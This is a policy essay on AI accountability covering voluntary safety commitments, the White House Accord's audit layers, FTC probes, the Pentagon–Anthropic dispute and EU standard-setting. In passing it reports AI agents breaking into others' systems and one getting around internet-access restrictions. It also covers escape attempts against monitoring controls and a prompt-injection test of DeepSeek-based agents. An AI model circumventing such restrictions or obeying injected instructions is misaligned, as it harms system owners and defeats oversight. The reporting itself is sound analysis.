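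Some points were also easy to earn. Wang and colleagues gave Meta credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the answers, partly because nobody had defined what phrases like "protecting children" required.

Neither review established whether the promises had changed companies' behaviour. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who advised the journalists and helped to write the academic study, said that companies might have taken the same measures anyway. That is consistent with the study's results, in which the first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the next eight 45 per cent. The researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

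The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on how much they disclose about their data, computing, models and users, whether or not they promised to. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14 and Anthropic 5. IBM scored 95, so a company can evidently stay in business while disclosing nearly everything the index covers.

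Part of the fall in scores comes from a harder test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers changed the questions and set stricter standards for several of them. They also added companies with low scores, such as xAI, and had to collect the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic. But some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 and withheld both in 2025, even though its overall score was among the highest.

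### Promises that became expensive

Testing a model takes staff and a few weeks, but a company that stops work on one can lose its place in the market. Anthropic made the best-known promise to stop in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023. The policy required stronger safeguards for more dangerous abilities and committed the company to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

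Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others continued, less careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also said that tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, that governments had done less than it had hoped, and that no company could provide some of the strongest safeguards alone. In place of the pledge, it promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

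The argument about rivals is reasonable, and supporters of binding law make the same one. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the pledge in 2023. The new rule applies only when Anthropic has a significant lead, when pausing would do little harm to its competitive position, and Anthropic itself judges whether it has that lead. If two equally advanced developers both adopted the rule, neither would have a significant lead, so neither would have to pause. OpenAI had made a similar exception in April 2025, when its Preparedness Framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

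In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that has campaigned for a pause in AI development, published its latest AI Safety Index. Its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were "moving the goalposts" by weakening earlier commitments, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that several companies had gradually reversed bans on military use of their models. The seven reviewers graded nine companies, and Anthropic came first with a C+. The grades reflect the institute's views about what matters, so they are weaker evidence than the policy changes themselves.

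California's SB 53 deals with only part of this problem. A large developer has to follow the safety framework it publishes, but it can change the framework, even to weaken it, if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

Several companies paused work within months of the newsletter Transformer's article on Anthropic's change, prematurely headlined "The end of voluntary pauses". According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company suspended reinforcement learning meant for deployment for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes halting outside cyber evaluations and suspending its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access.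 Keith's *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also delayed its newest model over safety concerns. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said his company had delayed a model too.

These pauses are evidence against the view that competition makes stopping impossible. OpenAI gave up weeks of training while its rivals continued, and no law required this. However, the companies stopped after their models had broken into other people's systems, when investigators and legislators were watching. Anthropic's old pledge, by contrast, was supposed to take effect before an accident. The companies also chose what to suspend and when to start again. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards, and outsiders had no way to check whether that confidence was justified.

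### The White House Accord, layer by layer

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Anthropic's Dario Amodei was more cautious, saying that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". The accord has no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise it (National Law Review).

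The companies committed themselves to four layers of control. The table applies the five-question test to each.

| Layer | Body acting for the public | Duty to explain | Power to demand more | Power to judge | Consequences the company can't refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | None | None | None | None | None |
| Internal checking team | None | Staff answer to the team | As far as managers allow | Yes, inside the company | None |
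| Outside auditor | None | As the contract provides | As the contract provides | Yes | None |
| Board committee | None | Managers answer to directors | Yes | Yes | For managers, but not for the company |

Internal controls are the technical and operational safeguards. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the wording, which commits companies to monitoring their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. Companies must also make sure that models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The commitment covers training, which many laws leave out, and its language on hacking closely matches the summer's break-ins. But a company can carry out these controls well without answering to anyone.

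The internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any faults. It could be the most useful layer, since its members would see problems first and know whom to ask. But they would be employees, so the managers whose work they criticised could reassign or dismiss them. The accord adds nothing to the whistleblower protection in California's SB 53.

An outside auditor or evaluator then assesses whether the controls and monitoring work as intended. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord sets no common testing method and creates no government-appointed auditor. The company chooses and pays the auditor, which may make the auditor less independent. It also decides what the controls are intended to do. If a company designed its controls to catch only half of all escape attempts and they caught half, an auditor could truthfully report that they worked as intended. Companies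 don't have to publish the audit, so the public might hear only that they passed.

The board committee receives reports from the auditor and the internal staff, and must make sure the company fixes any problems. It has more power than the other layers, because a board can demand any document and dismiss the chief executive. But its members are directors of the company, and at Meta, Zuckerberg holds most of the shareholder votes and can replace directors who obstruct him. OpenAI and Anthropic already had safety committees when they signed, so this layer added little for them. The accord does not specify what a committee should do when an auditor finds something serious, or whether it must stop a release.

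Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise, suited to each company's role and publicly verifiable. The accord does badly on all three. "Robust" controls are no easier to define than "empowered" teams were in 2023. Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, made the same promises as companies that mainly train models. Requiring an auditor is an improvement on 2023, when nobody had to check, but the public can't verify anything from an unpublished audit.

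### What the signatories have done since

OpenAI made the clearest move in November, when it signed agreements with four outside evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented the agreements partly as a way to meet its commitments under the accord. Apollo Research's review of safeguards is close to what the accord describes, but Goodfire's work for OpenAI's own researchers is not really an audit.

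The government has also started asking about progress. On 3 December, members of its AI task force met all six companies and announced dates for carrying out the accord, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place |
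| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments, because anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. The accord also gives the companies a public body to talk to, the task force, but it can't compel them to answer or penalise them for missing a date. The order of the deadlines is a little odd, since each company is due to hire its auditor a month before it must settle the minimum standards for the controls the auditor will check.

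Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a separate federal report on AI's risks and opportunities, due 120 days after Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October. The report is therefore due at about the start of February, just after the last of the companies' deadlines, so it could cover whether the companies had met them, if the government chose to ask.

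The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, Infosecurity Magazine reports. They have some experience of this through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Neither Nvidia nor xAI belonged to it at the end of that year, so the accord's signatories and the forum's members were not the same group.

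The Frontier Model Forum publishes technical reports, partly to help its members carry out their voluntary commitments. One report explains how a developer should respond when a model crosses a danger threshold. The developer applies safeguards, tests how well they work, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or release. Outside assessors can confirm that the company's tests measure the right things. The acceptable level of risk depends on how the company will deploy the model and on the wider risks at the time. Two members could therefore follow the procedure correctly and still reach opposite decisions about similar models.

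Such reports can still be valuable, because a shared vocabulary lets outsiders compare companies and a forum lets rivals warn each other about dangers they might otherwise keep secret. Bommasani made the second point to MIT Technology Review, but he also doubted that working through a body the companies fund was in the spirit of the 2023 promises.

The Forum's six members had the six highest scores in the study of those promises, averaging 74 per cent against 41 per cent for the other ten companies. This doesn't show that membership improved their conduct, because they are among the largest developers and have the resources to document what they do. The researchers also awarded one of the 30 points largely on the basis of membership. In the 2025 transparency index, which covered five of the members, all five finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid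 a low ranking but gain little from a high one. If so, peer pressure can produce a minimum standard but won't push the members far beyond it.

### When a broken promise becomes deception

The Federal Trade Commission can't enforce the accord itself, but it can use a company's public promise as evidence in a case under a federal law against unfair or deceptive business practices. To prove deception, the commission has to show that the company said or left out something likely to mislead reasonable customers, and that this mattered to their decisions. It doesn't have to prove that the company intended to mislead.

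Suppose a developer tells hospitals that an independent auditor checks its safety controls, but it has never hired one. The commission would have a fairly simple case, because the claim is false and a hospital might well have relied on it when choosing a model. The case would be much harder if the developer had hired an auditor and merely claimed that its controls were "robust". The commission would need to show what customers took the word to mean and that the controls fell short of it. The minimum standards due in January could help if the companies publish them, because the commission could then compare a company's conduct with the company's own written rule.

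The penalty may also take years to come, which is a long time in frontier AI. For a first deception, the commission usually obtains an order for the company to change its conduct, and large fines follow if the company violates the order. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over broken privacy promises, without a fine. In 2019, seven years later, it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order.

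The commission's current inquiry began in the summer of 2026, and officials confirmed it on 30 September, the day after the companies signed the accord. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the inquiry concerns alleged unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers. The commission had not said at that point whether it had found any violation. Two weeks later it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds marketing materials to the list, which suggests that investigators are comparing what the companies told customers with what happened.

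A case about the break-ins needn't depend on a promise, because the commission can also act against a practice as unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. That would suit the victims of a break-in better, since Hugging Face isn't complaining that OpenAI's advertising misled it.

Politics may affect how far the commission goes. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on the White House AI task force, which Engadget describes as aimed more at American leadership in the industry than at regulation. The Cato Institute likes the idea of enforcing the accord through the commission, but worries that officials could punish a company they disliked and excuse one they favoured, because the accord doesn't define "robust", limit the sanctions the government can use, or settle whether a favourable audit protects a company from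 legal action.

Enforcing voluntary promises also gives companies a reason to promise less. A laboratory that never signed the accord can't break it, and a signatory's lawyers will prefer "aim to" over "will". Anthropic's old pledge to pause was unusually specific, which would have made a breach easier to prove. Anthropic largely avoided that risk by changing the policy openly before it had to pause, because the commission would struggle to show that customers relied on a promise the company had publicly withdrawn.

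## Whether governments can be trusted with more control

A company can rewrite a promise when it becomes inconvenient, so supporters of binding law would give officials the power to prevent this. Those officials would need to understand frontier models and use their power lawfully and for the public. A government that understood the models very well could still use its power against critics, and a well-meaning government could miss what a developer was hiding.

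### Whether public institutes can keep up

The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the British science department, tests models for dangers such as helping with cyberattacks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, does similar work inside the US Commerce Department. The EU AI Office belongs to the European Commission and enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The staff and budget figures below date from 2024 and 2025 and may have changed since.

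| | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Probably a few dozen | About 125, many of them not working on safety |
| Budget | £66 million a year | $10 million for its predecessor in 2024 | €46.5 million to start with |
| Access before release | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees | Advance notice of the largest models, but no automatic access |
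| Power to compel a developer | None | None | Can demand documents, test models and order a withdrawal |
| A finding the developer had not published | Testers got past the safeguards of every system they tried | DeepSeek's models were unusually easy to hijack | None on a named frontier model by the end of 2025 |

In December 2025, the British institute reported that its experts had needed about ten minutes to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than seven hours to break those of a model released six months later. This is useful evidence that developers can improve their safeguards. But the institute didn't name the models, so customers couldn't tell which company had done better.

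CAISI named the developer when it tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025. It hid malicious instructions in material that AI agents would read while working. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents built on leading American models. CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's permission, because anyone can download the models. It would need an American company's cooperation to publish similar results about an unreleased model.

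The EU AI Office could start enforcing its rules only in August 2026, so its short record says little about its ability.

Governments can evidently hire people who are good at testing models. Supervising a company is harder, and none of these findings covered what managers knew or whether they had ignored a warning. Money would also run short. OpenAI's search of its own records cost more than $500,000 a day, which would have used up CAISI's $10 million within 20 days. A regulator would have to make the developer pay for such a search and then check a sample of the results itself.

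### What the Pentagon and Anthropic demanded

In 2026 the American government used some of its strongest powers against one developer, which makes it easier to study whether governments would misuse their power. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reconstructed the dispute from emails and sworn statements in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

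That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

In February, a Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to WFMD, a local radio station. Those were the two uses Anthropic's restrictions forbade, so the two sides disagreed mostly about who should decide. Under the Pentagon's clause, government lawyers would work out what the law allowed. Anthropic's restrictions would have remained even if the law changed or the lawyers found a way around it.

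On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation meant to keep dangerous products out of government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because Claude would have to be both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

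Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on non-military work. Formal designations followed in early March under two different laws. One relied on a memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, that called Anthropic "hostile". Two days after the memo's date, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement.

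### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic had to challenge the designations in separate courts. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* covers the Washington ruling, and RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) explains how the two laws' wording differs.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington |
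|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August, for Anthropic | 25 September, for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for its criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had a hearing first | Prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision were enough |
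| Practical effect | Other agencies can use Claude, and contractors can use it outside Pentagon work | The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found almost nothing to support the claim that Anthropic might sabotage its own product. Michael's memo had warned that the company could disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it can't access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it, and the government stopped relying on the claim. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier but ruled that the law gave Hegseth no power to make contractors boycott Anthropic in unrelated work.

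The Washington judges were more worried about the next version of Claude. Anthropic can train a model to refuse certain tasks, and the judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage". According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

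The difference in wording explains how one designation could be lawful and the other unlawful, but not why the courts disagreed about free speech. The passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) points out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years while the Pentagon kept buying from it, and that the Pentagon acted only after the company refused the contract term. This sequence is good evidence about what set off the dispute, but a weaker explanation for Hegseth's much broader boycott, which the California court had already struck down.

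Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. It argued that the ruling had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. As of 20 November, the court had not announced a decision. Morse (2026) expects the court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

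### Who was overriding whom

Supporters of the Pentagon think a private company tried to overrule an elected government. Voters can't remove Amodei as they can a president. MeriTalk reported that, after an early court decision in April, acting attorney general Todd Blanche wrote that operational control of the military belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Michael told the court that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to call for permission if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. A general could reasonably object to making that call during an operation.

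However, Anthropic could withhold only its own product. Hegseth told the company he had many other suppliers, none of which had raised these concerns. The objection would be much stronger if Claude were the only model that could do the job, and it may become stronger if the industry shrinks to one or two leading developers.

Anthropic's supporters think the government used national security powers to force a company to change its terms. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in Washington, wrote that a contractor would now have to "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. In *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, Foretek (2026) reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta was among those who urged the court to rehear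 the case.

Both readings are partly right, because the government did several things. It was entitled to insist on its own terms and buy from someone else, which is ordinary civilian control of the military. Trying to cut Anthropic off from unrelated customers was coercion. The designation that survived in Washington falls in between, since it affects other companies but only in their work for the Pentagon. Henderson's objection to it seems persuasive. A law passed to stop sabotage is an odd response to a restriction the company openly wrote into its contract.

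None of this made Anthropic accountable in Bovens's sense, because the Pentagon was trying to control how the military could use Anthropic's product. Military surveillance would not become accountable to the public even if one side won completely. Anthropic could drop its restrictions next year, and a Pentagon promise to stay within the law protects people only as far as the law does. Congress could settle the matter by deciding what the military may do with AI.

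### An agency that promoted what it regulated

The US Atomic Energy Commission is the standard example of the danger of giving one body conflicting jobs. A 1954 law opened nuclear power to private companies and required the commission both to encourage the industry and to protect the public from it. In 1961 the commission separated its regulatory staff from its development staff, but the same commissioners remained in charge of both.

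The US Atomic Energy Commission's interest in promoting nuclear power affected what the public learned. In 1965, researchers updating a study for the commission estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor could kill 45,000 people. The commission didn't release the work until 1973, under threat of a lawsuit. Small-scale tests in 1970 had also raised doubts about whether emergency cooling water would reach an overheating reactor core. When the commission held public hearings on the problem in 1972, some of its own experts testified that its safety rules were inadequate.

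Outside checks were uneven. The congressional committee that supervised the commission usually wanted more nuclear power. The Washington appeals court was tougher, ruling in 1971 that the commission had made "a mockery" of a new environmental law by refusing to examine some kinds of damage unless someone else raised them.

Congress abolished the commission in 1974, giving safety regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and development to another agency. The split helped but didn't solve the problem. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential inquiry found that the new regulator had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. Many of the regulator's staff had come from the old commission and brought its habits with them.

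### The Super Intelligence Force

The group that Trump created in October 2026 to coordinate federal AI policy has similarly mixed aims. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* quotes Trump's instructions to keep America in the lead and to protect "the interests and improve the lives of all Americans". Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* quotes the group's head as saying, "The risk of not being first is high."

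| Member | Main job | Other interest in the developers |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of national intelligence | Oversees intelligence agencies that use AI models |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission | His agency is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Emil Michael | Under secretary at the Pentagon | Buys AI for the military, and wrote the memo against Anthropic |
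| Scott Kupor | Head of the federal personnel office | Former managing partner of a venture capital firm |

The same four people therefore promote the industry, buy from it and investigate it on the state's behalf. Anthropic has to discuss its progress on the White House accord with a group that includes Michael, who wrote after the September ruling that "the hammer of justice has smashed" the company's arguments. An executive there might well hesitate to report a safety problem or refuse a contract. According to Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton*, the force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Nobody independent of the president has to approve its priorities.

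An important difference from the Atomic Energy Commission is that the force can't license a model or order a developer to change one. The danger would grow if Congress gave it those powers without changing who sits on it. CAISI would be a more natural choice for them, but it has a milder version of the same conflict. The Commerce Department has told it both to test American companies' models and to protect those companies from burdensome foreign regulation. The British institute and the EU AI Office also belong to larger bodies that promote AI.

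### What would make state power accountable

The California ruling depended largely on the government's published reasons. The law required Hegseth to put his decision in writing and to find that no less intrusive measure would do. Lin could then compare the written case with the evidence, and she noticed that Michael's memo was dated three days after Hegseth had announced the result. This check works properly only if officials give their reasons before they act. The Washington majority weakened it by treating missed steps as harmless, reasoning that an earlier hearing wouldn't have changed Hegseth's mind.

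Courts can force a government to defend its reasons, but they defer to it on security and can be slow. The California court blocked the measures within about a month. In April the Washington court refused to suspend the other designation, weighing harm to "a single private company" against the military's needs during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. That designation then stayed in force for more than five months before the court ruled on it, a wait that a small developer might not have survived.

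Legislatures are better placed to set limits in advance. The two cases had different outcomes partly because Congress had written "adversary" in one law and "any person" in the other, and it could amend the second with a single sentence. Congress was less effective as a check on this decision. Hegseth notified several committees, as the law required, but his letters didn't describe any less intrusive measures he had considered. A committee that shares the government's enthusiasm may not ask about alternatives, as the history of nuclear power shows.

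Separating functions is the most important safeguard for a safety regulator, because it removes some of the temptation to misuse its power before anyone has to go to court. If Congress gave CAISI the power to demand developers' records, it could forbid the agency to promote the industry or pass those records to military buyers. Congress could also require CAISI to publish its reasons for every order, with trade secrets removed, and give developers a quick appeal to a judge. Developers would then answer to CAISI, which would answer to the courts and Congress. The agency would still need enough money and experts to understand the records it received.

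## How a European AI standard is written, step by step

The European Union relies partly on outside experts because government has too few of its own. Under the AI Act, private standards bodies write much of the technical detail for "high-risk" systems, such as software used in hiring, policing or critical infrastructure. The European Parliament's research service reports that by October 2026 the European Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models and was pointing developers to a code of practice instead. The high-risk standards would still matter to a frontier developer that sold, for example, a recruitment tool built on its model.

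By early December 2026, only one standard, EN 18286, had gone through the whole process. It covers quality management, meaning a company's procedures for assigning responsibility, controlling design and testing, and keeping records. Article 17 of the AI Act requires every provider of a high-risk system to have such procedures.

| Step | Who may speak | Who votes | Who can stop the text |
|---|---|---|---|
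| Request | The Commission, after consulting the standards bodies and groups for small firms, consumers, workers and the environment | Member states, in a committee | The Commission or the committee |
| Acceptance | National standards bodies, with some European organisations observing | National standards bodies | National standards bodies |
| Drafting | Experts, stakeholder groups and Commission observers | National delegations, if they can't reach consensus | A majority of the delegations |
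| Public enquiry | Anyone, through a national body | National standards bodies | National standards bodies, if a second enquiry also fails |
| Formal vote | National standards bodies, which must explain a no vote | National standards bodies | Enough national bodies voting no |
| Assessment and citation | Commission officials | Nobody in the standards bodies | The Commission, by refusing to cite the standard |
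| Objection | A member state or the European Parliament | Nobody in the standards bodies | The Commission, by withdrawing the citation |

### The request and the drafters

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the AI standards in May 2023. The two organisations' technical boards, on which the national bodies sit, vote on every request and could have refused this one. They accepted, but each standard then needed its own approval as a project and a commitment from at least five national bodies to take part. According to the newsletter writer adamleonsmith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the quality-management project was approved in October 2024, 17 months after the request.

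Once a project is approved, CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026) bars national standards bodies from publishing a new national standard that contradicts the planned European one or adds requirements within its scope, unless the technical board allows it. A country that finds the European draft too weak therefore has to argue for a stronger one inside the committee.

That committee is Joint Technical Committee 21, or JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021 with a Danish secretariat. Each country sends one delegation. Experts appointed by the national bodies do the detailed drafting in working groups. The European Commission said in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that Small Business Standards, a group representing small firms, led the working group for the quality-management standard. The consumer group ANEC also contributed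 from the start, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

Seven Commission officials were registered as observers when the Commission replied. They could attend meetings, explain the law and criticise drafts, but they had no vote and did not draft the text. Outsiders see much less, because CEN and CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to the organisations taking part. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the process more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

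### Why an existing ISO standard would not do

CEN and CENELEC must first check whether a suitable international standard already exists. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI within an organisation, was an obvious candidate. The European Commission ruled it unsuitable for Article 17, citing "foundational differences" in its concept of risk and the purpose of its management system.

ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty. In management standards, that usually means an effect, good or bad, on an organisation's objectives. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm.

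Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Its tests show that the software wrongly puts 50 in every 1,000 parents returning from leave at the bottom of the list, compared with 10 in every 1,000 other applicants. If the company's objectives are to keep its clients and avoid lawsuits, it would assess how the error affects those objectives. It could rate the risk as low if clients like the shortlists and few parents ever learn why they were rejected. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires the company to assess effects on individuals and society, but leaves it considerable freedom to decide how much those effects matter.

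Under the AI Act, the risk is the harm to the parents, and satisfying clients doesn't reduce it. The company has to consider how likely the software is to reject parents unfairly and how serious it is for them to lose a chance at a job.

According to the law firm CMS, the European draft, known as prEN 18286 while it was open for comment, therefore linked quality to legal compliance and the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights instead of customer satisfaction. The recruitment company would have to treat the error as a quality problem even if every client renewed its contract. The draft applied to providers of any size. A company that already had a quality system, such as one for medical devices, could build the new controls into it.

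A quality-management standard governs how a company works, so it doesn't set a limit on how many unfair rejections the recruitment company can make. Other parts of the AI Act cover the software's data and accuracy, and JTC 21 was still writing the standards for those parts.

### Consensus and the public enquiry

Before a draft goes to the public, the committee's chair must decide whether there is consensus. A member can still object, as long as no important interest keeps opposing the text on a point of substance. Unanimity is more demanding, and CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* defines it as the absence of negative votes.

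For example, one delegation might want the standard to require companies to consult trade unions before changing a recruitment tool. The others agree to a broader duty to consult affected people. If the unions and most delegations accept this, the chair can declare consensus even though the first delegation still wants its original wording. If the unions and several delegations still object, the chair should keep looking for a compromise.

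A unanimity rule would let that one delegation block the standard or demand an unrelated concession for its support. Under simple majority voting, the others could ignore it from the start. Under consensus, the others must answer the objection but don't have to accept it. A minority can delay a draft but not veto it, because if the committee has tried everything and there is still doubt, its national members can settle the matter by majority vote, provided they record any sustained opposition.

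The public enquiry normally lasts 12 weeks. National bodies collect comments from anyone who wants to make them and vote on the draft at the same time. The committee must decide what to do about every comment, though it doesn't have to accept any of them. If this vote is favourable and the committee accepts no technical changes, it can skip the formal vote that would otherwise follow. If there is still no consensus after a second enquiry, the committee can't hold a third and must either drop the project or consider publishing the text as a document with less force than a European standard.

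The enquiry on the quality-management draft opened on 30 October 2025 and ended in January 2026. The draft then went to a formal vote, which closed on 11 June, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

### Counting the votes

National bodies have eight weeks to vote yes or no on the final text, or abstain, and they can't attach conditions. Under CEN's rules, a standard needs yes votes from at least 55 per cent of the countries voting, and the countries voting yes must have at least 65 per cent of the voting countries' total population. Abstentions don't count towards either figure.

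CEN has members outside the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. For standards that the Commission requested, CEN therefore counts votes twice, once for all members and once for EEA members only. CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy* attributes this to a 2022 EU regulation and gives EEA members the final decision if the two results differ.

Suppose there are 12 member countries. Ten are in the EEA and have 300 million people in total, and the two outside it have 100 million. The percentages show the share of voting countries in favour, followed by those countries' share of the population.

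| How the countries vote | EEA count | Full count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven EEA countries with 210 million people vote yes, and all the others vote no | 70%, 70% | 58%, 53% | Adopted |
| One of the seven, with 30 million people, votes no instead | 60%, 60% | 50%, 45% | Rejected |
| That country abstains instead | 67%, 67% | 54.5%, 49% | Adopted |
| That country votes no, but both outside countries vote yes | 60%, 60% | 67%, 70% | Undecided |

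The two outside countries can't stop a standard that the EEA members support. If the EEA members don't support a standard, the two countries can at most prevent its immediate rejection, as in the last row. JTC 21 would then have two weeks to discuss it and advise the technical board. If the board couldn't agree, its EEA members would decide by a final weighted vote. The table also shows that an abstention can let a standard through, so a country with serious doubts should vote no.

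CENELEC instead requires a simple majority of the votes cast and 71 per cent of the weighted votes, using its own table of weights. Each joint project follows the rules of whichever organisation leads it. JTC 21 can change the lead by simple majority, which could affect the result of a close vote.

Companies, civil society groups and the Commission have no vote at this stage. They have to persuade a national body beforehand, because after the vote the committee can change the technical content only to correct a serious defect, and only with the technical board's approval.

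CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules. When both counts are favourable, every member has to adopt the standard nationally and withdraw any national standards that conflict with it. When only the EEA count is favourable, a member from outside the EEA that voted no can ignore the standard. The British standards body has issued it as BS EN 18286:2026, although the AI Act isn't part of British law.

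### What the Commission's citation adds

When EN 18286 came out in July, companies could buy and follow it, but following it gave them no special legal protection. The Commission first had to assess the standard and cite it in the EU's Official Journal.

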